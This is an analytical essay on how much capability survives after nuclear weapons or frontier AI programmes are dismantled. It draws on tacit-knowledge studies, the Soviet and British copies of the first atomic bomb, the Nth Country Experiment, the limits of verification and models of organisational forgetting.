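# What capability remains after a weapons or frontier AI programme is dismantled

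## What can remain when a programme ends

Governments have ended nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, some by choice and some under pressure, and companies often drop technical projects. Workers cut up machines, destroy or dilute stocks and close sites, sometimes while foreign inspectors watch. The ability to do the work may remain after all this. That matters to others who may have acted on the assumption that it was gone, such as a neighbour that disarmed in return or a government that lifted sanctions.

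Most specialists think a nuclear weapons capability cannot be completely eliminated. In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) divide that capability into fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a weapon), delivery vehicles such as missiles, and the people and infrastructure of the weapons complex. They write that dismantling institutions may be easy but eliminating the underlying knowledge is virtually impossible, and they call what survives the "echoes" of a programme. The remaining questions are how much survives, for how long, and whether outsiders can tell. The same questions now arise for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Some people propose halting its development, but no state or company has yet dismantled an AI programme under verification, so most of the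 evidence has to come from older technologies.

### Capability, activity and intention

Residual capability is what a state, company or group can still do towards restarting a programme after it has ended. It is measured by the time, money and people a restart would require, and by the risk of detection. Because it is a matter of degree, the question of whether a country still has the capability usually needs to specify what the country would be able to do, and by when.

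A live programme differs from residual capability in having a budget, staff with assignments, and a goal. A retired weapons engineer who now teaches physics is part of a country's residual capability, but he becomes part of a live programme if a ministry pays him to keep the old designs current, whatever the ministry calls it. Some arrangements fall in between. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 but kept paying to be able to resume it. In 1993, the Clinton administration required the Department of Energy to stay able to test within 24 to 36 months of a decision to do so. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how staff at the Nevada Test Site ran exercises and kept a roster of retirees with testing experience.

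Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, distinguishes a state's capacity to reverse disarmament (resources, materials, expertise, infrastructure) from its intent to do so. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. A country with a large civil nuclear industry has considerable capacity but may not want weapons, and a country that wants them may lack the capacity to build them. Intent can also change faster, because a new government can change it in a week but cannot train a workforce that quickly.

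### People, records, equipment and organisation

A programme's people can outlast it, as the Nevada retirees did, and so can its records, equipment and materials. A closed plant may leave drawings, test results and operating manuals in an archive, where anyone with access can copy them. The equipment and materials need not be military. Ritchie points out that a state with reactors for submarines, or with a mature civil nuclear industry, is better placed to rearm than a state with neither.

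A programme also depends on the organisation that makes its other parts work together. Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force, cited by Ritchie, counts 15 specialties in an underground nuclear test, from drilling and diagnostics to nuclear chemistry. A country might employ a competent person in each specialty and still have no group that has carried out a test together. Running a test also requires knowing who hands what to whom and who may stop the work.

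Each of the four can survive without the others. Ritchie borrows from the sociology of technology the idea that a technical system breaks down when its elements are no longer linked. The elements may then disappear, lie dormant or become part of other systems. While they last, somebody can reconnect them, which is easier because it has been done before.

### What documents do not carry

Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied, for example as drawings, data, procedures and code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by doing and by working beside someone experienced, and documents do not fully convey it. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study from a field unrelated to weapons production, gives a reason to doubt that all of a programme's knowledge is explicit. If some of it is tacit, the programme's archive may not be a fair measure of what remains.

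The TEA laser was a new kind of gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure, when others had not got much above half of that. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked. It was also modest equipment, costing perhaps £500 to £2,000, and a person who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

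The literature was nearly useless to people who had not already built a laser. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Laboratories learned to build one through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one running. Four of the twelve transfers of information he mapped involved people moving for a long period. Respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the device.

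Part of the trouble was that the successful builders did not know which details mattered. A member of the Canadian laboratory could see that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, only because of his own earlier experience. Laboratories could also overestimate the importance of a detail. One received equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that the tolerances were tight, and could not do the machining. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both sets of electrodes worked.

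Collins names several limits of the study. He chose a new, experimental field, which was likely to show the effect, and he does not claim that no laboratory could ever succeed from publications. Scientists who felt in competition also deliberately withheld information, answering questions truthfully without volunteering what the visitor had not thought to ask, and early articles served more to claim priority than to instruct. Fuller documents might have worked better, but it is unclear how much. When an unusually detailed article did appear, with scale drawings and part numbers, an American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors. Collins (2001) later found that missing tacit knowledge caused part of a delay in repeating a laboratory measurement.

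A dismantled programme's archive overstates the remaining capability if everyone who used it has died or moved on. Destroying the archive may achieve little while those people still work nearby. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, take this argument furthest, claiming that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented.

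### How long a restart takes

Reconstitution time is the time from a decision to restart a programme until it regains a stated level of capability. It depends on the level chosen. In 2017, for example, the US Department of Energy planned on 6 to 10 months for a simple nuclear test, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability.

An analyst can estimate how long a restart would take by listing the tasks involved, estimating the length of each, and working out which must wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, determines the total time, so shortening tasks outside it does not bring the restart forward.

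Take a restart with three tasks, and with numbers invented purely for illustration: five years to obtain the material, three to rebuild the equipment, two to relearn the skills. If all three start on the same day and run in parallel, the programme is back after five years, because the material is slowest:

reconstitution time = max(5, 3, 2) = 5 years

If more of the skilled staff have gone and relearning takes four years, the restart still takes five, because the material takes five years. The skills are ready one year before the material instead of three, but nobody outside would see a difference in the restart date. Losing skills delays this restart only if relearning takes more than five years. If relearning takes seven years, the restart also takes seven.

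If every task must wait for the one before it, the total time is the sum of the durations, so each extra year of relearning adds a full year. The table gives both cases, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Material | Equipment | Skills | In parallel | One after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Some skills lost | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Most skills lost | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
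| Hidden stock of material | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hidden stock, most skills lost | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

Most restarts would mix the two patterns. If staff must spend two years relearning their trade before they can start the three-year job of rebuilding the equipment, those tasks take five years in total, the same as producing the material, and any further loss of skill delays the restart. Of the cases in the table, a hidden stock of material should worry an inspector most. If the tasks can all run in parallel, the stock cuts the restart from five years to three, and skills that did not affect the date before become the main obstacle once relearning takes more than three years.

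Planners can only guess how long a restart would take, and they can be far wrong. A 2021 study at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which Ritchie cites, concluded that the United States would struggle to conduct a nuclear test within the required time. Despite the exercises and the roster of retirees, the test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote that the testing process would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

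### Why inspectors can count objects but not skills

A state that ends a programme under an agreement normally declares its sites, stocks and equipment. Inspectors check the declaration for correctness (whether what it states is true) and completeness (whether it leaves anything out). To check correctness, they go to the declared sites and count, weigh and measure what is there. Completeness is harder to check because they have to look for things whose location nobody has given them.

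The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) found that detecting undeclared stocks was much harder than verifying declared ones. Procedures and technology existed to verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence. But a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of undeclared weapons, and even without shielding their radiation is detectable only from about 100 metres or less.

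Several methods can narrow the gap. If each declared weapon carries a tag, any untagged weapon is direct evidence of a violation. Auditors can compare production records with each other and with old satellite photographs, and inspectors can ask for confidential interviews with the people most likely to know. Measurements of impurities in the graphite of an old reactor can reveal how much plutonium it made over its life, with an error of perhaps 2 per cent. In a large programme, even that error represents a lot of plutonium. For the 76.4 tons from the graphite reactors at Hanford, in the United States, the National Research Council put the resulting uncertainty at about 1.5 tons.

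Inspectors struggle to verify even the correctness of a declaration about skills. They can locate and tag an object, and the state no longer has it once it is destroyed. But a person can teach a skill without losing it, and cannot surrender it or prove that he has forgotten it. Inspectors can count engineers, read their employment histories and find out where they work now, but this shows only how many people may have the skill. A practical test would require the engineers to do the work that the agreement forbids. Collins's laser builders could not have written down everything that made their lasers work, which suggests that a declaration of tacit knowledge would be incomplete even if the state were perfectly honest.

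### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Diplomats call for "irreversible" nuclear disarmament, but states have never agreed on what the word means. Ritchie treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A disarmed state that is determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed, so he thinks the practical aim is to make rebuilding harder and less attractive. He builds on a 2011 study by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo for VERTIC, a British verification group, which ranked the possible outcomes of disarmament by how costly and difficult rearming would be. The scale runs from a state that has dismantled its warheads but kept everything else, including the components, to one that has given up its weapons and all means of producing them. Ritchie extends it to limits on civil reactors and fuel plants, then to major conventional weapons and even to a society's attachment to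 military power. He does not say that disarmament requires all this, and limits on civil plants would conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On his account, a state moves along the scale as the condition of its whole weapons complex changes. He includes in the complex materials, competencies, institutions and "meanings", the shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. A complex lasts only if people fund it, recruit for it and train the recruits. In weak decline, production stops but the other elements stay in place, and restarting can be straightforward. In strong decline, the elements have decayed or scattered, and restarting comes close to inventing the weapons again.

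Ritchie's main evidence is the United States in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest after the Cold War, nuclear careers in the armed services became less attractive, and the laboratories lost expertise. The closure of one plant, Rocky Flats, all but forced the country to stop making a type of missile warhead, and an estimate from the period was that relocating the lost capabilities would take 12 years or more. This happened even though the government meant to keep its arsenal, and it eventually spent heavily to stop the decay. Ritchie infers that decay would go further, and perhaps quickly, in a state that had decided to disarm.

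The inference is reasonable, but Ritchie calls the analysis speculative because no established nuclear-armed state has disarmed. Many of the loudest warnings at the time also came from people who wanted the complex restored, and they may have exaggerated its problems. The result also depends on the weapon. Ritchie accepts that a relatively simple bomb for delivery by aircraft would be easier to bring back than a compact thermonuclear warhead for a missile.

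New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* rejects the word "irreversible" because difficulty, time and cost are matters of degree. Ritchie offers irreversibility only as a guiding ideal, so on this point the two sides differ in little but wording. The paper also claims that building from scratch would be "vastly easier that second time" because everyone now knows that it is possible and many understand the basics, and here the disagreement is substantive.

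The laser study supports the claim only in part. The Canadian inventors had persisted despite being told, in writing and in speech, that their principle could not work. Later groups were spared that doubt because they knew the laser was possible. They had also read the articles, yet they still failed until they had dealt with someone who had built one. A second attempt is likely to be much easier while members of the first team are around to help. Once they are gone, a new team starts with only the archive and the knowledge that the work can be done.

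## Soviet and British attempts to copy the first American atomic bomb

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union and Britain each set out to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped on Nagasaki the following month. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the bomb but nobody who had worked on it. The British had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, but who had left their papers behind. Neither country was restarting an old programme, but the two histories give some idea of how much documents and returning staff help a state that is. A state that restarts from an archive after its staff have died is in roughly the Soviet position, and one that can call a few of them back is closer to the British.

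MacKenzie and Spinardi built much of their case for "uninvention" on these programmes. They begin with how badly the Americans underestimated the original task. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the first plans for the laboratory allowed for 43 people. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because it had taken on the purification of plutonium. Most of the basic physics was in place by April 1943, when Robert Serber summarised it for the first recruits in five lectures. The remaining work was largely engineering, in fields that the physicists did not know well.

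### The Soviet copy: documents without people

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission to Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a description of the bomb. In 2019 historians identified a fourth Soviet spy in the American project, Oscar Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

Fuchs's papers went to Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and to a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on their own design. Khariton, interviewed at 89 by Higgins in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, recalled that the physicists argued over what to do with the papers. The New Mexico test and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki settled the argument. They showed that atomic bombs worked, and the papers described a design that the Americans had already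 tested. Even so, the eminent physicist Peter Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that the American way was long and expensive and that the Soviet Union should find its own.

The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. Khariton at first named 70 people for the new design laboratory, and an official asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The physicists had little experience of production, so in 1948 the laboratory had to bring in a mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy to run the engineering. A second senior engineer took charge of the electrical work. The finished bomb differed from the American one only in minor ways.

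Khariton made two statements about the value of the papers that seem to conflict but can both be true. He told Higgins that the papers brought the first Soviet test forward by two or three years. In a passage that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, he said that they did not substantially reduce the experimental work, because his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The Soviet team learned from the papers which approach would succeed, so it did not have to develop as many alternatives in parallel as the Americans had. It still had to do the work on the approach it chose.

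The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the time saved by espionage lower, at a year or two. Khariton also had a stake in who got the credit. Former KGB officers were claiming much of it for the spies, a claim he and Smirnov rejected in *The Khariton version*. At least one senior intelligence official sided with the physicists. Vyacheslav Trubnikov, the first deputy head of Russian foreign intelligence, says in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* that a person can't simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it.

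Some of the repeated work came from distrust and secrecy rather than missing skill. Khariton's team redid the American calculations partly to check that the papers were not disinformation. Secrecy also kept the stolen material from people who could have used it. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and they investigated these for themselves. A state returning to its own archive would have less reason to distrust it or hide it from its scientists, so it might repeat less work than the Soviet team did.

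Making the copy also trained the people who made it. Two years after its first test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of its own design that Khariton said was much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful.

American forecasters were poor judges of how long the Soviet Union would take to build its first atomic bomb, even though they knew the technology thoroughly and had only one country to watch. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that their forecasts ranged from two years to 20, while some predicted it would never happen. The news of the 1949 test shocked almost everyone.

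### The British copy: people without their papers

British scientists, including refugees from fascism, had led the way in arguing that an atomic bomb was feasible, and several members of the British mission played central roles at Los Alamos. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration. When Britain began its own bomb project in 1947, it chose to copy the American design, as the Soviet Union had. Former members of the mission helped write a working manual from memory. Fuchs was particularly useful because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the laboratory's work and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken written material away with him.

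The team hoped that the manual would spare Britain most of the work done at Los Alamos. The team's members could clearly list the bomb's components and explain the principle, but they knew less about how to make the components. Twenty or so people, spread through a laboratory of thousands, had not taken part in all of its work. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, for example, was sketchy. They had to relearn how to make and handle other radioactive materials, and to repeat experiments whose detailed results were still in the United States.

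The team had trouble with manufacturing even in areas where it felt confident. Castings came out flawed or the wrong shape, and the team never fully cured some of the defects. For some electrical parts, engineers often had to invent a way to build them, which production workers then had to practise until they perfected it. In the year before the October 1952 test, the team was still solving serious design, assembly and supply problems, some at the last moment.

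British planners seem to have greatly underestimated the task. In November 1944, the first plans for a postwar atomic research establishment provided for fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. At the start of 1952, the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The comparison is rough, because the early plan was for one research establishment and the later figure covers the whole programme, but the weapons staff alone was more than twice the size of the planned establishment.

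Britain did not produce a copy either. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. Assembly in flight raised a new safety problem, and in September 1950 William Penney, the project's head, reluctantly changed the design. The team changed it again in 1951. Each change made what people remembered from Los Alamos less useful. A state restarting its programme could have the same problem if its safety rules, aircraft or suppliers had changed since it last built a weapon.

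Britain took five years and the Soviet Union four, but the two programmes differed in too many ways for this to show that documents are worth more than people. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority. In Britain, other parts of the state resisted releasing skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on producing fissile material. The British also had some written knowledge, in the manual. The comparison does show that even two dozen experienced people with a manual could not bring with them everything a weapons programme needed.

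### Livermore, Pakistan and other programmes

The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, in September 1952. Staff with the right clearances could read everything Los Alamos had written down, and Los Alamos gave some technical help. But few of Livermore's staff had designed a nuclear weapon before, and poor relations between the two laboratories made it harder to work face to face. Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both failed. The first left more than half of the tower that had held the device standing. A hydrogen bomb test in April 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, and Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

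Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, treats these failures as evidence that documents are not enough. They are weaker evidence than they look, because Livermore was trying new designs rather than copying an existing one, and experienced designers might also have failed with its first device. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's anniversary book (2022) describes the founding staff as setting out to be a "new ideas" laboratory, and an older history by the laboratory presents the first test as a trial of a new type of device.

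Pakistan's case comes closer to a test of copying. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that had worked in a Chinese test in 1966. Pakistan still needed several years to master the technology, and one official reportedly compared the gift to a recipe, which does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. Dennis, relying on news reports, adds that in 1982 China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and judges that the gift did little to speed Pakistan up. These accounts come from officials and journalists describing a covert programme, so the details may be wrong.

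MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that France or China tried to copy another country's design when they built their first bombs. Some French scientists had worked on fissile material in the Manhattan Project, but not on weapon design. China had Soviet advisers until 1960. The Chinese remembered the weapons designers among them as "mute monks" who read but did not speak, though the two who departed in 1960 left behind some shredded papers that were still legible.

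| Programme | Written knowledge of an earlier design | People from an earlier programme | Start to first test | First test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | None | 1942–1945 | Worked |
| Soviet Union | Detailed description from spies | None | 1945–1949 | Worked |
| Britain | Manual written largely from memory | More than twenty | 1947–1952 | Worked |
| Livermore | Access to Los Alamos records | A small minority of its staff | 1952–1953 | Failed |
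| France | None known | Some, from fissile material production | 1955–1960 | Worked |
| China | Fragments left by Soviet advisers | None | About 1955–1964 | Worked |

### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. By the late 1980s the American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, based mostly on well-established physics, but they regarded the programs as approximations that they had to adjust against explosive tests. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. Knowing when to trust the program took judgement, which younger designers acquired by working with older ones who criticised their proposals. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and found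 that he could not.

The designers said that a physicist with a suitable background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a maximum of eighty around 1976. Another put the number nearer seventy.

Production also depended on these people. No specification was complete, so workers in the plants learned to fill the gaps. When a part had a nick or a scratch, plant staff asked the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

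MacKenzie and Spinardi base their argument for uninvention on the loss of tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is very hard to lose once many people have stored it, short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge decays if nobody practises it and can disappear if the people who have it train no successors. They see no reason in principle why developing it again should be easier than it was the first time. If the design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for long enough (they suggest two generations), a state that wanted them back would therefore have to reinvent them, even if it still had the old drawings. They expect this to take a large effort and enough time that other governments might detect it before it succeeded, especially if the state also had to produce new fissile material.

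They acknowledge, however, that everyone would still know nuclear weapons are possible, which makes governments more willing to fund an attempt, and that related skills would survive in other industries. They also cannot rule out that a state content with a crude weapon could avoid much of the work.

A pause in American testing that began in 1958 and lasted about three years gives some idea of how the loss might begin. Older staff recalled that people trusted the computer programs more as the pause went on, particularly after some senior colleagues had left. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on many weapons. If those memories are accurate, a team can lose some of its judgement while becoming more confident. Its members might then give an inspector an honest but overly optimistic estimate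 of how quickly they could restart.

### Problems with the evidence

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that, in the programmes they could study in 1995, all first tests outside the United States seem to have succeeded. This counts against any strong claim that bomb-making skill can pass only from person to person, since the Soviet, French and Chinese teams developed it without such contact, using large staffs and a great deal of money. They also had good reason to be careful, because fissile material was so expensive that it made no sense to economise on design work, and Khariton's team feared what would happen to them if the test failed. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will not stop a determined programme but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The first tests fit the prediction of higher costs better than the prediction of early failures, though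 the teams may have had many failures in the workshop before the tests.

The dates in the table are weak evidence of how long it takes to acquire the skills. All the programmes except Livermore had to produce fissile material while they designed the bomb, and the supply of material may have determined the date. Khariton suggested that plutonium was so scarce that the Soviet Union had no bombs between its first two tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the dates have this limitation and decline to estimate how many years design alone takes.

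Livermore is the best guide here because it could draw on the existing American stock of fissile material. It took two and a half years from opening to its first success, with experimental designs and many opportunities to test. If the reports about Chinese uranium are right, Pakistan also had enough material for a bomb and still needed years. This limited evidence suggests that a state with a hidden stock of fissile material and no experienced staff would need years to make a weapon, but probably not decades.

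The interviews have a different weakness. Some of the designers were arguing against a comprehensive ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that computers could not replace people with testing experience helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. The designers are therefore less likely to have invented the point for political reasons, although people in the same institutions may share assumptions.

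A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons, whose designs were so close to not working that small errors mattered. A restarting state would probably begin with a larger, simpler bomb, which tolerates larger errors, and might not need ten years to train its designers. The argument is also weaker for hydrogen bombs. Four countries moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb after the United States, and three of them did so faster.

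Machines can also replace skills. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician who could get it to work, but now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. By the mid-1990s a weapons programme could buy computers as fast as those the American laboratories had used in the early 1970s, along with much of the measuring and manufacturing equipment that earlier programmes had built for themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Iraq bought a great deal of such equipment and still had no bomb by 1991. Even so, a state that restarted after forty years would have better tools than when it stopped, and would not need to recover every lost skill. Nuclear power, mining and conventional munitions would have kept some related skills in use.

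### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore set up the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether physicists with no weapons experience could design a bomb from published sources. The "Nth country" was the next, unspecified country to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified parts of the records. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use only unclassified literature, but the laboratory gave them computing and other technical support. They had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, because the organisers worried that an expert might give something away by raising an eyebrow.

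The two-person team worked part-time for about three years. It chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States had used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The final design apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to build it. After the last briefing, James Frank, the experienced designer who edited the report, told the team that its bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

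This is strong evidence that a state can produce a credible design without experienced designers. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material, not know-how. The point about fissile material is consistent with the experiment's cost estimates, which were about $60 million for a plant to produce plutonium and about $10 million a year to run it, including the salaries of several hundred people.

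The experiment is much weaker evidence about manufacturing know-how, since nobody built the bomb. Dobson and Selden finished at roughly the point where the British project started. The former Los Alamos staff in Britain could already list the components and explain the principle by then, and most of their difficulties came afterwards.

The team also had more help than a small country would. According to Nautilus, when the physicists wanted to run a test they described it in writing, and anonymous weapons designers at Livermore worked out the result and sent it back. The team therefore drew on the designers' experience without meeting them. It was confident that its design needed no explosive test, but had to hear from Frank that experts agreed. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed the participants in the top quarter of American physicists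 with doctorates.

Frank thought that skill still mattered despite the result. Introducing the briefings, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer.

### Knowledge that changes

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, offers a different reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi, arguing that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialities and changes rather than vanishes. MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence supports the claim that it is spread widely, since designers depended on machinists, chemists, explosives specialists and production workers, and the Soviet team got into difficulty when it had too few engineers. If knowledge is spread this way, the number of remaining designers is a poor measure of what a country can still do. A country could still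 have much of the other expertise after losing most of its designers, and it could be unable to make the parts even if all of them stayed.

It is harder to tell whether the change amounts to a loss. Since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, its laboratories have assessed their weapons using inspections, non-nuclear experiments, simulations and old test results. John C. Hopkins, the former Los Alamos official who doubted that testing could simply resume, and David Sharp argue that the scientific basis for these assessments is eroding, because nobody has tested the effects of ageing and remanufacture in a nuclear explosion. Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, takes the warning seriously enough to suggest an independent evaluation in the letter *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*. MacKenzie and Spinardi also list a John Hopkins of Los Alamos among their interviewees. If he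 is the same man, his warning is not independent support for their argument.

Throughout this period the American laboratories have had budgets, recruits and existing weapons to study, all of which a dismantled programme would lack. Its chemists and electrical engineers could keep developing their skills in civilian work, but people who had learned to judge weapon designs, or to make parts used only in weapons, would have no lawful way to practise. Sims's reply therefore applies best to skills with civilian uses, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument to skills specific to weapons.

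## How fast skills fade when production stops

It is hard to measure how quickly weapons skills fade, because governments keep the work secret and may want to exaggerate or play down the loss. Shipyards and aircraft factories give better measurements, because a company that stops production has no reason to hide what it can do, and its accounts show how many hours of labour each unit took. Two American nuclear cases are closer to a dismantled weapons programme, because the government lost the ability to make something it still wanted.

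### A model of forgetting

Labour per unit usually falls as a factory makes more of the same thing. The traditional learning curve counts every unit the factory has ever made equally, so experience can only grow. Economists who study forgetting let older experience count for less:

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t)

c(t) = A × E(t−1)^(−b)

E(t) is the factory's stock of experience at the end of month t, counted in units of output, and q(t) is the number of units it made that month. The retained share, δ (delta), is the fraction of last month's experience that the factory still has this month. It lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − δ is the monthly rate of forgetting. The input needed to make a unit in month t is c(t), normally measured in hours of labour. A is the input needed per unit when the stock equals one unit, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply this input falls as experience grows.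 If b is 0.32, for example, doubling the stock cuts the input per unit by about 20 per cent.

When production stops, q is zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every month. After n months the factory has δ^n of it left, where δ is the share retained each month. After a year, about 3 per cent is left if δ is 0.75, and about 61 per cent if δ is 0.96.

| Share retained each month | Left after one year | Left after five years | Time to lose half |
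|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | Almost nothing | 2.4 months |
| 0.85 | 14% | Almost nothing | 4.3 months |
| 0.94 | 48% | 2% | 11 months |
| 0.96 | 61% | 9% | 17 months |
| 0.97 | 69% | 16% | 23 months |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | Never |

Labour costs change less than these percentages suggest. If the learning exponent b is 0.32, a factory that retains 0.96 of its knowledge each month and stops for a year needs about 17 per cent more labour for its next unit than before the stop, while one that retains 0.75 needs about three times as much labour as before.

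The same equations cover a factory that slows down. If it makes q units every month, its stock eventually settles at q/(1 − δ), where it loses as much each month as it gains. That is 25 months' output at a retained share of 0.96, but only four at 0.75. Cutting production to a tenth eventually cuts the stock to a tenth, which roughly doubles the labour per unit when b is 0.32. A government that keeps a small production line open therefore keeps some skill, but can expect to lose much of the efficiency of the large one.

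### Wartime ships and an airliner

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated the retained share from the building of Liberty ships, some 2,700 cargo ships that American yards built in the Second World War. The ships had a standard design, which made the yards easy to compare. The economists related each yard's monthly output to its hours of labour, number of shipbuilding berths and stock of experience, to find which retained share best explained the yard's productivity.

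A yard's recent output explained its productivity much better than its total output since opening. The data fitted a model in which a yard kept about 75 per cent of what it had learned from one month to the next, which leaves about 3 per cent after a year. The economists also found that yards that opened later started out more productive, apparently because they had learned from the earlier ones. Once a yard was running, however, it did not seem to benefit from what other yards learned afterwards.

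In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Peter Thompson used records from the US National Archives to estimate rates of forgetting far below the earlier ones, and concluded that the true rate may be zero. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes the writer César Hidalgo as putting the 1990 estimates at 15 to 25 per cent a month and Thompson's at 3 to 6 per cent. Hidalgo adds that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but that is true only at 6 per cent a month. At 3 per cent it would take almost two years. The quoted range also excludes zero, which Thompson considered possible.

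Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined the labour that went into individual L-1011 TriStars, a wide-body airliner of which Lockheed built 250. Demand fell sharply in the mid-1970s, and deliveries dropped from 41 in 1974 to fewer than ten in 1978. Labour per aircraft rose as production slowed, whereas it should have fallen or stayed level if Lockheed had kept all its experience. Benkard estimated that the company retained about 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next, so about 61 per cent would survive a year without production.

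The L-1011 is probably the better guide to a programme that winds down, since its output fell a long way and stayed low for several years. The shipyards were launching vessels almost continuously, so Argote and her colleagues had to infer the rate of forgetting from ups and downs in output. A year of complete idleness is well outside the conditions they observed.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some apparent forgetting may be the result of a change of product. A yard that switches to another kind of vessel becomes less productive for a while even if nobody has forgotten anything, and in a model that treats all ships alike, this drop looks like lost experience. Thompson had detailed enough data to allow for changes in the mix of ships. Lockheed also changed its product when it introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 with a longer range. Benkard allowed for this and found that experience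 on one version carried over only partly to the other.

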